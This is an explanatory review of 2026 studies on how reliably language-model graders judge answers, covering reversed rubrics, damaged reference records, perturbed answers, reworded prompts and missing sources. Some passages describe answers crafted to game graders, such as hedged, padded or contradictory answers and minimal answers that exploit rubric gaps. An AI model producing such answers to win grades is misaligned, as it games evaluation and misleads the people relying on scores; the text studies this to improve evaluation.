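A rubric can be reversed in the same way as a reference. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with clinician-written criteria. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewrites by hand. The conversation and the answer stayed the same. The grader's verdict reversed as expected in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when LLaMA had.

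The grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the graders that developers use for serious work in 2026. Also, probably not every reversal should have changed the verdict. Suppose the original criterion is that the answer gives the correct starting dose, and the reversed criterion is that it gives a *wrong* dose. An answer that gives no dose fails both, so a perfect grader would return the same verdict twice. If the reversed criterion were instead that the answer does *not* give the correct dose, exactly one of the two would hold. The inspection confirmed that the meaning had been reversed, but that does not guarantee that every answer meets one of the two criteria.

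The detailed results are consistent with this problem. The grader failed 82.4% of Gemma's answers under both versions of the criterion and passed 0.8% under both. For LLaMA's answers, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%. But a grader that simply tended to fail answers would produce the same pattern.

A companion experiment suggests that the grader was indeed poor. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, and the grader judged both under the unchanged criterion. It got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Overall, it passed about 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and failed about 60% of those meant to violate it, while random guessing would give 50% for each. Some of Mistral's answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but we can't learn much about how rubrics affect a competent grader from one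 this close to chance.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the rubric, without the answer or the conversation. On held-out criteria, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was between 0.80 and 0.88. Always predicting the more common verdict would give 0.50. The grader gave a fail more often on longer criteria and on those containing words such as "fail" or "not".

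This result could occur even if the grader judged every answer correctly, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording often reveals which. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would provide a useful comparison. If it predicted the grader's verdicts much better than the human ones, the rubric's wording would be influencing the grader in ways the criteria don't justify.

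### Trusting a damaged record

Graders can also rely too much on what their prompt supplies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied graders that check whether an answer cites a document still in force. The study used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each faulty answer cited the old standard for a date after its replacement. The grader's prompt included the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that stated the replacement. In most runs, the prompt also included a line from a record of replacements.

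With a correct record, each of the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A program that only checked the record would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each grader caught.

| Grader | Documents only | With damaged record | Damaged record labelled as an unverified note | Damaged record with a warning that it is incomplete |
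|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the record than without it. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, although the two halves overlapped and the comparison rests on 36 standards. The graders made no comment on most of the faults they missed. Even when the only information in the line was that no replacement was recorded, which was true, they caught between 0 and 11 faults.

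The grader had some reason to trust the record, since the prompt presented it as the result of a lookup and didn't indicate that it might have gaps. The record also prevented other mistakes. Among 48 correct answers that cited an older standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 when it saw only the documents and to none when it also had the record. When the warning was added, it again wrongly objected to 8. The warning seems to have made the grader rely on the documents instead of the record, without making it better at weighing one against the other.

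Graders may reject a false reference but accept a false record because models have learned a lot about Shere Khan and very little about which internet standard replaced which. Another possible explanation is that newer models defer more to their prompts. GPT-5 accepted nearly all the absurd references in the study by Lee and colleagues, and its successor GPT-5.5 accepted many of the record's errors. No experiment has yet tested the same graders on both false references and false records.

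### Matching and checking

One objection to the swapped-reference experiment is that a grader should refuse to pass "Bing Russell". Lee and colleagues reply that a grader given a reference should apply it, whether or not it is true. They are right if the grader's job is to check whether an answer matches the reference. A benchmark may ask about a fictional world or about an office whose holder changed after the grader was trained, and a grader that "corrects" such a reference introduces an error. If the job is to check whether an answer is true, the reference is only evidence, and a good grader should sometimes overrule it. Shah and colleagues set this second task, so the same deference to the reference counts as a failure there.

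The objection does not justify GPT-4o's verdicts, though, because rejecting a bad reference is useful only if the grader then recognises the right answer, and GPT-4o usually did not. If we re-mark its verdicts on the random SciQ swaps by whether it passed true answers and failed false ones, its accuracy is 50.2%, hardly better than the 49.8% it scored when marked on matching the reference. It rejected the false answers but also 85.5% of the true ones.

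In ordinary benchmarks, references are more often incomplete than absurd. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders given references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references omitted an acceptable answer. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error. The paper recommends trusting matches and consulting independent facts when the reference does not settle the question.

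A grader could also report that its reference looks wrong instead of silently choosing a side. When Shah and colleagues added a code for a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none. A developer who wants such reports would have to test whether the chosen grader makes them.

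## Changes of meaning that graders miss

A third way to test a grader is to keep the question and the standard fixed and damage the answer, for example by reversing a fact, changing a name or deleting an important sentence. The score should fall if the verdict tracks meaning. How often the score falls depends on the kind of damage and on what the scoring rules allow the grader to deduct marks for.

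### A checklist from 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful baseline because it sorts damaged answers into 22 kinds. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, answer 500 prompts and then damage its own answers. Graduate students checked the edits and counted them as damage only if they deserved a lower mark. The result was 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless rewrites.

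GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and damaged answers without seeing a reference. The table shows how often the damaged answer scored lower, first with a plain prompt that asked for an explanation and a score and then with a scoring guide added. The first four examples come from the study, and the others illustrate its categories.

| Damage | Example | Score fell, plain prompt (%) | Score fell, scoring guide (%) |
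|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | "2 + 3 = 5" becomes "2 + 3 = 6" | 75 | 68 |
| Reversed fact | "will have" becomes "won't have" | 53 | 35 |
| Wrong name | "Poland" becomes "London" | 49 | 33 |
| Wrong number | "1987" becomes "1887" | 41 | 23 |
| Final answer contradicts the working | The working gives 5 cents, the last line 10 cents | 55 | 51 |
| Key fact removed | An answer about capacitors no longer mentions storing charge | 36 | 1 |
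| Vague or irrelevant text | Advice on managing time loses its specifics | 33 | 2 |

With the plain prompt, the grader missed about half of the reversed facts and nearly two thirds of the omissions. It did better on mathematics, where it could check each step, but was much less reliable when only the last line was wrong. A teacher might also give such an answer most of the marks for correct working, but a benchmark that marks only final answers would count it as wrong.

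Even these rates probably overstate how often the grader detected a change of meaning, because with the plain prompt its score also changed on 29% of the harmless rewrites. The scoring guide reduced that figure to 4%, but it also made the grader less responsive to real damage. This may be partly because the guide allowed only scores from 1 to 3, and one wrong date in a long answer may not justify losing a whole point. Widening the scale to 5 points helped slightly.

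Providing the original answer as a reference made a much larger difference. GPT-4-Turbo then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual damage and 4% of those with damaged reasoning, but it also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless rewrites. Llama-3-70B marked down nearly everything, giving full marks to just 1% of the factually damaged answers and 13% of the harmless rewrites. The test was unusually easy, since each damaged answer was a near copy of its reference and the grader could compare them line by line.

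### Reversals, deletions and filler under a rubric

Unlike the scoring guide in that study, many newer benchmarks list the facts that each answer needs, and this changes which kinds of damage to an answer lower its score.

In *RubricRobustness*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers already scored by two rubric-based systems, HealthBench (for medical questions) and WildBench (for general ones). They then damaged more and more of the answers' sentences by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text.

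Scores fell sharply as the number of reversals grew, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by 25%. The slopes and this threshold measure different things, so they don't show how much larger the effect of reversals is. *RubricRobustness* treats the weak response to irrelevant text as a blind spot, on the grounds that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever an answer is damaged.

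The weak response has a simple explanation that does not involve poor reading. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes how the related benchmark HealthBench Professional computes a score:

score = points for the criteria met / maximum points available

Suppose an answer earns 7 of 10 points. Adding four irrelevant paragraphs leaves the score at 0.70, because the answer still meets the same criteria. Reversing the meaning of a sentence that earned 3 points should lower the score to 0.40, but reversing one that no criterion covers would leave it at 0.70, even with a perfect grader. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that reversals often change something the criteria cover, while filler usually doesn't. Enough filler did lower the scores, perhaps because some criteria concern clarity or because the useful parts became harder to find.

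Deletions should be easy to catch under such a rubric, because each criterion tells the grader what to look for. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tested this on 30 long reports by AI research agents. Deleting every passage that answered one of the rubric's questions lowered the average score on that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text barely moved, so the graders were responding to the missing content, not just the shorter length. However, of the 27 targeted questions, 7 showed no drop in score with the first grader and 5 showed none with the second.

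This result is far better than GPT-4-Turbo's 1% for removed facts, but the test was easier, because the removal of every passage on a question is easier to notice than the removal of one fact. A rubric also helps only with omissions its writer anticipated.

*RubricAtlas* also tested filler, by adding 40% irrelevant text to the reports. The scores did not change detectably, which the paper presents as good news because it means that agents gain little by padding. The other study counts the same outcome as a failure. Both readings are reasonable. Filler that makes no false claim about the subject should not affect a score meant to measure correctness. But burying the advice in irrelevant text makes an answer less useful to a patient or a client, so a rubric meant to measure usefulness needs a criterion for that.

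To find such gaps in a rubric, *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion, using omissions, vagueness and shallow reasoning wherever the rubric allows them. If that answer is bad and scores full marks, a grader that reads better will not help. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) offers some support for this. It held the rubric and an adversarial answer fixed and switched the grader among three Claude models, which changed whether that answer scored at least as well as a baseline in only 4 of 60 cases.

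*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the most optimistic case for rubrics. Six inexpensive model configurations answered 24 open-ended exam questions and then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the graders only 0.2%. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. This shows that inexpensive graders with a good rubric can agree with each other and give scores that depend on the answer. It is much weaker evidence that they catch small errors, since whole answers by different models usually differ in more than one fact.

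### One changed sentence in a long document

An answer's length can also cause graders to miss a change of meaning. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by inserting "not", replacing a name, or switching between "and" and "or". Seven models then scored how similar in meaning each changed passage was to the original, from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude 5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

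All seven models lowered the score most for negation, less for a changed name and least for changes to "and" and "or", but the size of each drop varied widely between models. For single-sentence passages, the average similarity score between a passage and its negation was 18 with GPT-4o and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were instructed to give credit for shared subject matter, so a score of 52 for two opposite claims may be less generous than it looks.

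When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. Neither model is clearly wrong about similarity, because nearly all the sentences are identical. But a similarity score can mislead someone who uses it to decide whether an answer is correct. If the changed sentence answers the question, the passage can be 95% the same as the reference and still be entirely wrong. A developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol with a pass mark of 90 would accept almost all of these negated passages.

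GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to 5 or 6 more points when the change came in the first half of the passage. For the other models, the difference was about one point at most. When Aksoy and colleagues surrounded the changed sentence with text on an unrelated topic, the average score rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit, by up to 9.7 points. They suggest that a changed sentence can contradict related text around it, which makes the change look more serious. People, by contrast, often overlook errors that fit the topic.

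Graders in this experiment may have detected a change even when they penalized it lightly. With one of the prompts, Gemma 4 put three quarters of the "and"/"or" swaps in the band reserved for completely equivalent documents, most often at 98, but it scored identical documents at 100 more than 99% of the time. It apparently detected the swap and treated it as trivial, although in a contract the same swap can change who owes what. The large penalties for negation do not prove that the models understood it, because every negation inserted the word "not", and a model that treated any added "not" as a serious change would have produced the same ranking.

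### Near-nonsense on the right topic

If graders reward an answer for sharing words and subject matter with the right one, they should also be lenient towards on-topic nonsense. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) found this leniency in a competition where graders were given a source text and a question and scored an answer from 0 to 100. The graders were Gemma-3-27b, Mistral-7b and GPT-4.1-nano, all fairly weak models by 2026 standards.

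In one test the organisers shuffled the words of the answer or replaced the source text with one of a different kind. Gemma's average score fell from 83 to 33 and GPT-4.1-nano's from 66 to 13, but Mistral's fell only from 62 to 55. In two further tests the organisers paired answers with the wrong questions or garbled the questions, and Gemma still gave averages of 59 and 67. Šindelář and Bojar concluded that graders confuse correctness with similarity of meaning, since the graders often gave fairly high scores to nearly nonsensical answers that were close in topic.

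Some of the high scores were deserved. When a question had nothing to do with its source text, one of the tested models replied that the text did not provide the information, and Gemma gave that reply 100. The organisers doubt that such replies explain the whole result, and Gemma's scores on one ordinary item support this view. The task was to decide which of several political statements a fact-check concerned and whether the statement was true. Gemma gave 100 to both the correct answer, "TRUE, SECTION C", and "FALSE, SECTION C", although the fact-check concluded that the statement was true.

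That last case is a plain reversal, which rubric-based systems catch well. But Gemma had no reference answer or rubric here and had to work out the verdict from a long text, so the *RubricRobustness* result for reversals should not be extended to graders without a detailed standard.

### Faults that graders overlook and faults that do not count

Reversals and arithmetic errors leave a false statement in the answer, which a grader can check against a reference or its own knowledge. An omission leaves no such statement, so catching it requires information about what the answer should contain. This would explain why reversals are usually easier to catch and why a detailed rubric helps so much with deletions. Filler makes no false claim about the question, and grading rules often don't penalize it. A low catch rate alone does not show whether a grader missed a fault or detected it but had no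 reason to lower the score.

A grader's written explanations help to separate errors it missed from errors it detected but didn't penalize because of the scoring rules. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the damaged answers that had kept their scores and used another model to search the explanations for any mention of an error. That model found mentions for only a few of the answers. Unless the explanations left out errors that the graders had detected, the graders of 2024 mostly failed to detect the damage, and the scoring rules were only a small part of the problem.

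Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A grader scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. The grader could also write a note about a suspected bug. To establish the truth, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's actions, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

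In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of 9 such patterns (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that the analyst confirmed. Pooled over several batches, the system caught about 18% of confirmed patterns, though this estimate is rough. The paper credits the two catches to the final pass-or-fail check, but that check flagged nothing in the 100 conversations, which include the smaller batch. The catches may have come from a separate log of low scores.

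These figures are weak evidence of how well the grader read the conversations, because the final check did not use its scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faults in the cart or in confirming the order. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because none of its three categories fitted, and all 220 conversations passed. In one type of conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the allergy against the items already chosen. The grader had no category for safety, and it also filed the failures it logged from these conversations under brand voice.

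Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detects the defect but the system discards the observation. The claim about discarding is well supported. The claim about detection is less certain, because they sorted the grader's notes by keyword and did not check them against the human review. The grader wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, whereas two annotators who independently labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%), so many of the notes could be false alarms. Only one analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and the disagreement between the two annotators suggests that careful readers also miss some. All the conversations were generated for testing, with extra weight on difficult cases, so the rates would probably differ with real customers.

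Other results from 2026 show that scoring rules do not fully explain what newer graders miss either. Chen and colleagues' graders, for example, missed most overclaiming even though it was the only fault they had to judge. Graders also miss errors when they lack the source or the expertise to recognise them, and another criterion would not be enough to fix this. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues predict that, for their agent, adding categories for safety and for the state of the order would get faults labelled correctly but would recover few of those that depend on several turns of the conversation. For these, they propose giving the grader a record of how the cart and the order changed from turn to turn. They have not yet tested either remedy.

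## Changes of wording that move the grade

A grader that reacts to real damage to an answer's meaning may also react to harmless changes, as GPT-4-Turbo sometimes did in the 2024 checklist study. Researchers measure this error by editing an answer's wording, spelling, length or layout in ways meant to preserve its meaning. Several of these experiments are hard to interpret because the edits did change the meaning.

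### Synonyms and paraphrases

Deng and colleagues used a software library to alter student answers to school science questions, then had Qwen2.5-72B grade the altered answers against a reference. Paraphrases and added hyphens left the grader's accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Typing errors, filler words and errors typical of scanning software lowered it. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it most. The paper plots these effects without giving exact figures.

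Two examples in the paper help explain why swapping single words did more harm than rewriting whole sentences. One question asked what happens when a switch in a circuit is closed, and the reference answer was "The motor will run." The grader passed a student's answer, "The motor will go on", but correctly failed it after the software changed it to "The alarm will go off". In the other example, the software turned a correct comparison of minerals into a sentence containing the words "none others them same materials". The grader failed this answer too, but the reason it gave was that the student had named quartz, which appears nowhere in the answer.

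Deng and colleagues caution that synonym substitution may have lowered accuracy because the new sentences were ungrammatical or meant something different, so the result can't show how much of the drop was due to grader error. A program that swaps words without regard to context will sometimes change a claim, so people need to check the edits before treating them as meaning-preserving.

Paraphrasing could also have changed individual verdicts without changing overall accuracy. Even with only two grades, correct and incorrect, the grader was right on just 76% of the unaltered answers, so paraphrases could have corrected some verdicts and spoiled others. Counting the individual verdicts that changed would show whether this happened.

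### Spelling, reading level and padding

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) gives exact effect sizes for a wider range of changes. In the test it studies, students read about a difficult situation, such as a conflict between two project leaders, and write how they would handle it. The test measures skills like collaboration, so spelling and style should not affect the score. A GPT-5-series model checks each response for signs of the relevant skill, and a formula fitted to human marks turns these signs into a score from 1 to 5.

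The researchers altered 545 responses in various ways and scored them again. The table shows the new average scores and Cohen's *d*, which is roughly the change in the average divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Change to the responses | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
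| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the situation added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a first-year college reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
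| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Spelling errors had very little effect until the text was barely legible. The sharp drop at 40% is reasonable, since by then many words are unrecognizable and some of the meaning is lost.

Reading level had a small effect. Walsh and Ivan call the differences negligible for texts up to about six school grades apart, but the average score rose by 0.33 points from the simplest versions to the most complex. The simplest versions may have scored lower because the model that rewrote the answers dropped some of the content, rather than because the words were shorter. Those versions averaged 42 words, compared with 54 for the originals.

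Padding did not help either. Adding a summary of the situation made responses 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged, and repeating the whole response lowered it by 0.29 points. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, in which repeating the text raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. That study tested an essay scorer based on a transformer, the type of network on which language models are built. A likely reason for the difference is that a scorer trained directly on human marks can learn that good essays tend to be long, while a system that looks for particular behaviours is unlikely to reward the same one twice.

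The stock phrase, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised scores slightly. But it also describes how the student would behave, so it isn't pure padding.

The last two rows test the opposite requirement, that the score should fall when a response doesn't answer the question. Scores did fall, but responses written for a different question on the same skill still kept about 65% of their original points above the minimum of 1. The system evidently gives credit for general signs of collaboration even when they are unrelated to the situation described.

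These results come from one scoring system and one test, and both researchers work for the company that administers the test. The results are also averages, so individual scores could have moved in opposite directions.

### Layout

*Judge Reliability Harness* tested changes that leave every word in place, such as extra blank lines, spaces and indentation. Four graders scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on two sets of safety questions, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often, on average, they gave the expected score.

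| Change to the answer | Essays (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout, range over three tests | 35.0–52.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

The paper concludes that layout does more harm than paraphrase. This holds for the essays and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrase did much more harm. The essay results are weak evidence about layout, because the graders did no better on exact copies than on most of the reformatted essays. Each test used only about ten answers, so a single answer could move a grader's result by ten points. The HarmBench figures may reflect a real effect of layout, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

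### Long and hedged answers

Chandak and colleagues had left open whether a grader with a reference would pass vague answers or ones that list several possibilities. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question in four ways:

- an ordinary answer of 3 to 4 sentences
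- a long answer of 10 to 15 sentences
- a hedged answer, which could be vague or include several possibilities if the model was unsure
- a contradictory answer, which gave the correct option near the start and a wrong one near the end, and presented both as valid

Four small graders then scored the answers against the reference, once as pass or fail and once with partial credit from 0 to 1.

The long and hedged answers generally scored lower than the ordinary ones, though Khatore and colleagues had expected them to score higher. The contradictory answers also generally scored lower. The main exception was Gemma-2-2B, a very small grader that passed every answer in some of the sets.

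The detailed results for hedged answers on GPQA Diamond are more mixed. With pass-or-fail grading, hedging raised the average score in 5 of 16 combinations of grader, answering model and question type, and 3 of those 5 involved Gemma. With partial credit, it raised the average in 7 of 16, all with answers written by Qwen2.5-7B. These gains were small, with *d* at most 0.30, while the largest loss was *d* = −0.79.

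The paper also concludes that pass-or-fail grading is harder to game than partial credit. Its main evidence is how often a manipulated answer scored higher than the ordinary answer to the same question. For hedged answers on GPQA Diamond, this happened in 0% to 9% of cases with pass-or-fail grading and 13% to 49% with partial credit. But under partial credit, a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as a success, so some of the difference comes from how success is defined. The average effects offer weaker support. Across all 16 combinations, hedging lowered grades by about the same amount under both schemes (*d* = −0.14). Without Gemma, it lowered them more under pass-or-fail grading (−0.22) than under partial credit (−0.12).

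Other studies have found that graders prefer longer answers, and several differences could explain why this one did not. Khatore and colleagues had the models write new answers instead of lengthening existing ones, and the prompt for hedged answers told the models that accuracy was unnecessary. Some of these answers probably scored lower because they were worse, so the experiment shows that these strategies rarely raise grades, but not how graders respond to length alone.

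The grading task was also different. In studies of length bias, the grader often sees two answers with similar content and picks the better one. Without a reference, the prompt doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and the extra detail may be useful. People often choose the longer answer too; human voters did so in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons from MT-Bench (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026, *JudgeSense*). When a grader only checks whether an answer matches a short reference, extra sentences don't help an answer that already matches, and each one might contradict the reference.

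### Rewording the grader's instructions

The wording of the grader's own prompt can also change the verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 graders 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". Graders sometimes give different ratings even when the instruction stays the same, so the researchers repeated the same instruction and subtracted that disagreement from the disagreement between the two versions. Claude Haiku gave the same rating for the coherence of a summary 99.8% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% when the wording changed, a difference of 20.6 percentage points.

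On average, rewording the instructions reduced agreement by 18.1 points for coherence ratings from 1 to 5, 5.7 for yes-or-no verdicts on facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Newer graders were often, but not always, less affected. On coherence, agreement fell by 33.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but by 18.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions meant the same thing.

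Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did check whether reworded grading prompts still set the same task. They had a model write four paraphrases of each established prompt and asked people whether the versions set the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100. Five graders then used all the versions on 12 datasets. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' κ (which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts), was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. When the wording changed, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the paper's results for individual graders average 0.40. Ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

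The true effect on grading is probably smaller than this drop suggests. Fleiss' κ treats scores of 7 and 8 as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 10, so a prompt that made a grader one point stricter throughout would lower κ sharply without changing how it ranked the answers. On the yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of the five versions 94.7% of the time, and κ can be low even when agreement is this high. The paraphrases could also shift the standard. In one pair, one prompt asked whether a reply was "understandable" and the other whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", and a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

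Rewording the prompt hardly changed how well scores correlated with human scores. On the three datasets with public human scores, the best version's correlation was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. Rankings of models were less stable on some tasks. When four models answered reading questions from SQuAD v2, 43.3% of their rank positions changed between versions of the prompt, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one set of open-ended conversations, no positions changed, even though exact agreement was much lower on this type of task. Subasic and colleagues do not establish why, but rankings change easily when models have nearly equal scores, and each ranking used only 100 answers per task.

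The researchers recommend combining the verdicts from several versions of the prompt. Accepting a score only when more than half of the versions agreed on it gave the highest correlation with people's scores, between 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompts. Part of this gain may come from leaving out difficult answers, since only 59% of cases reached a majority. A simple average of the versions' scores leaves out no cases, and its correlation was still 0.54 or 0.55 on all three datasets. Running the same prompt five times might also have helped, but they did not test this.

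### A "strict" instruction that stopped some graders from grading

Instructors may also edit a prompt to make a grader tougher. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested such an edit on a 35-point university computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked every submission, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. With the normal prompt, the marks from 17 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) differed from the average human mark by 2.85 to 7.49 points, depending on the model.

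The researchers then replaced the prompt's opening line with a "strict grader" preamble that called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." For 14 of the 17 models, the average error rose above 8 points, the researchers' limit for usable grading. Three models awarded almost no points, with averages of 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B and 0.56 for GLM-4-9B.

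The sentence about partial credit was enough on its own to make two of the three models tested stop grading. The harsh tone had little effect. The normal prompt already asked for a "strict but fair" assistant, and calling the model harsh without the other two sentences changed the error by less than two points in each model.

This edit therefore changes the standard as well as the wording, and a grader that follows it should give lower marks. But that doesn't justify giving zero to a whole class whose human marks averaged about 26 out of 35. The graders never ran the code, so they could only guess whether it worked. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the grader's written explanation listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions it gave zero.

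Stronger commercial models became less accurate but remained usable. The average error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten of the open-weight models worse graders and seven better. Most of the models graded this exam too generously with the normal prompt, so the added harshness cancelled some of the error. A developer who tested the preamble only on this exam, with one of those seven models, might have adopted it as an improvement.

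Training on human marks largely removed the problem. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 marked examples from both exams. When grading students left out of the training, all five models agreed with the human markers at least as well as the markers agreed with each other. After training, the strict preamble and two other harsh versions of the prompt changed the models' average error by no more than 0.32 points.

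## What a grader must know and be shown: proofs, law, medicine and essays

A grader can understand every sentence of an answer and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. It may lack the document the answer is supposed to be based on, or the expertise to notice a bad step in a proof. In other cases, experts disagree about what the answer deserves, so there is no single correct verdict. The most serious of these problems varies by domain, and a more capable model mainly helps with the lack of expertise.

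### Errors that only the source reveals

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the errors. Someone asked what it costs on average to add a second storey to a house. The system looked up three passages but replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A grader given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same grader was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

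A grader that sees only the reply could not find this error by reading more carefully, because the same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. The grader's input is identical in both cases, so apart from random variation it must return the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them. A grader can sometimes supply missing information from its own knowledge, but knowing what builders charge doesn't reveal what these three passages contained.

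To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues had graders judge the same items with and without the source. The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On RAGTruth, the graders had to quote the faulty text and were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of the text marked by people that the grader quoted and the share of the grader's quoted text that people had marked. On the other sets, the score is balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The last three rows of the table are for Gemini alone.

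| Test | Score | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, three graders | F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| LLM-AggreFact (claims about documents), three graders | Balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| FRANK (news summaries) | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| HaluEval (dialogue) | Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| HaluEval (summaries of long documents) | Balanced accuracy | 0.689 | 0.700 |

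On RAGTruth, Opus 4.8 without the source scored 0.119 lower than a mid-tier grader with it, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest of the three. Supplying the source isn't always enough, since the gains on HaluEval were small. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader could not use a source of that length.

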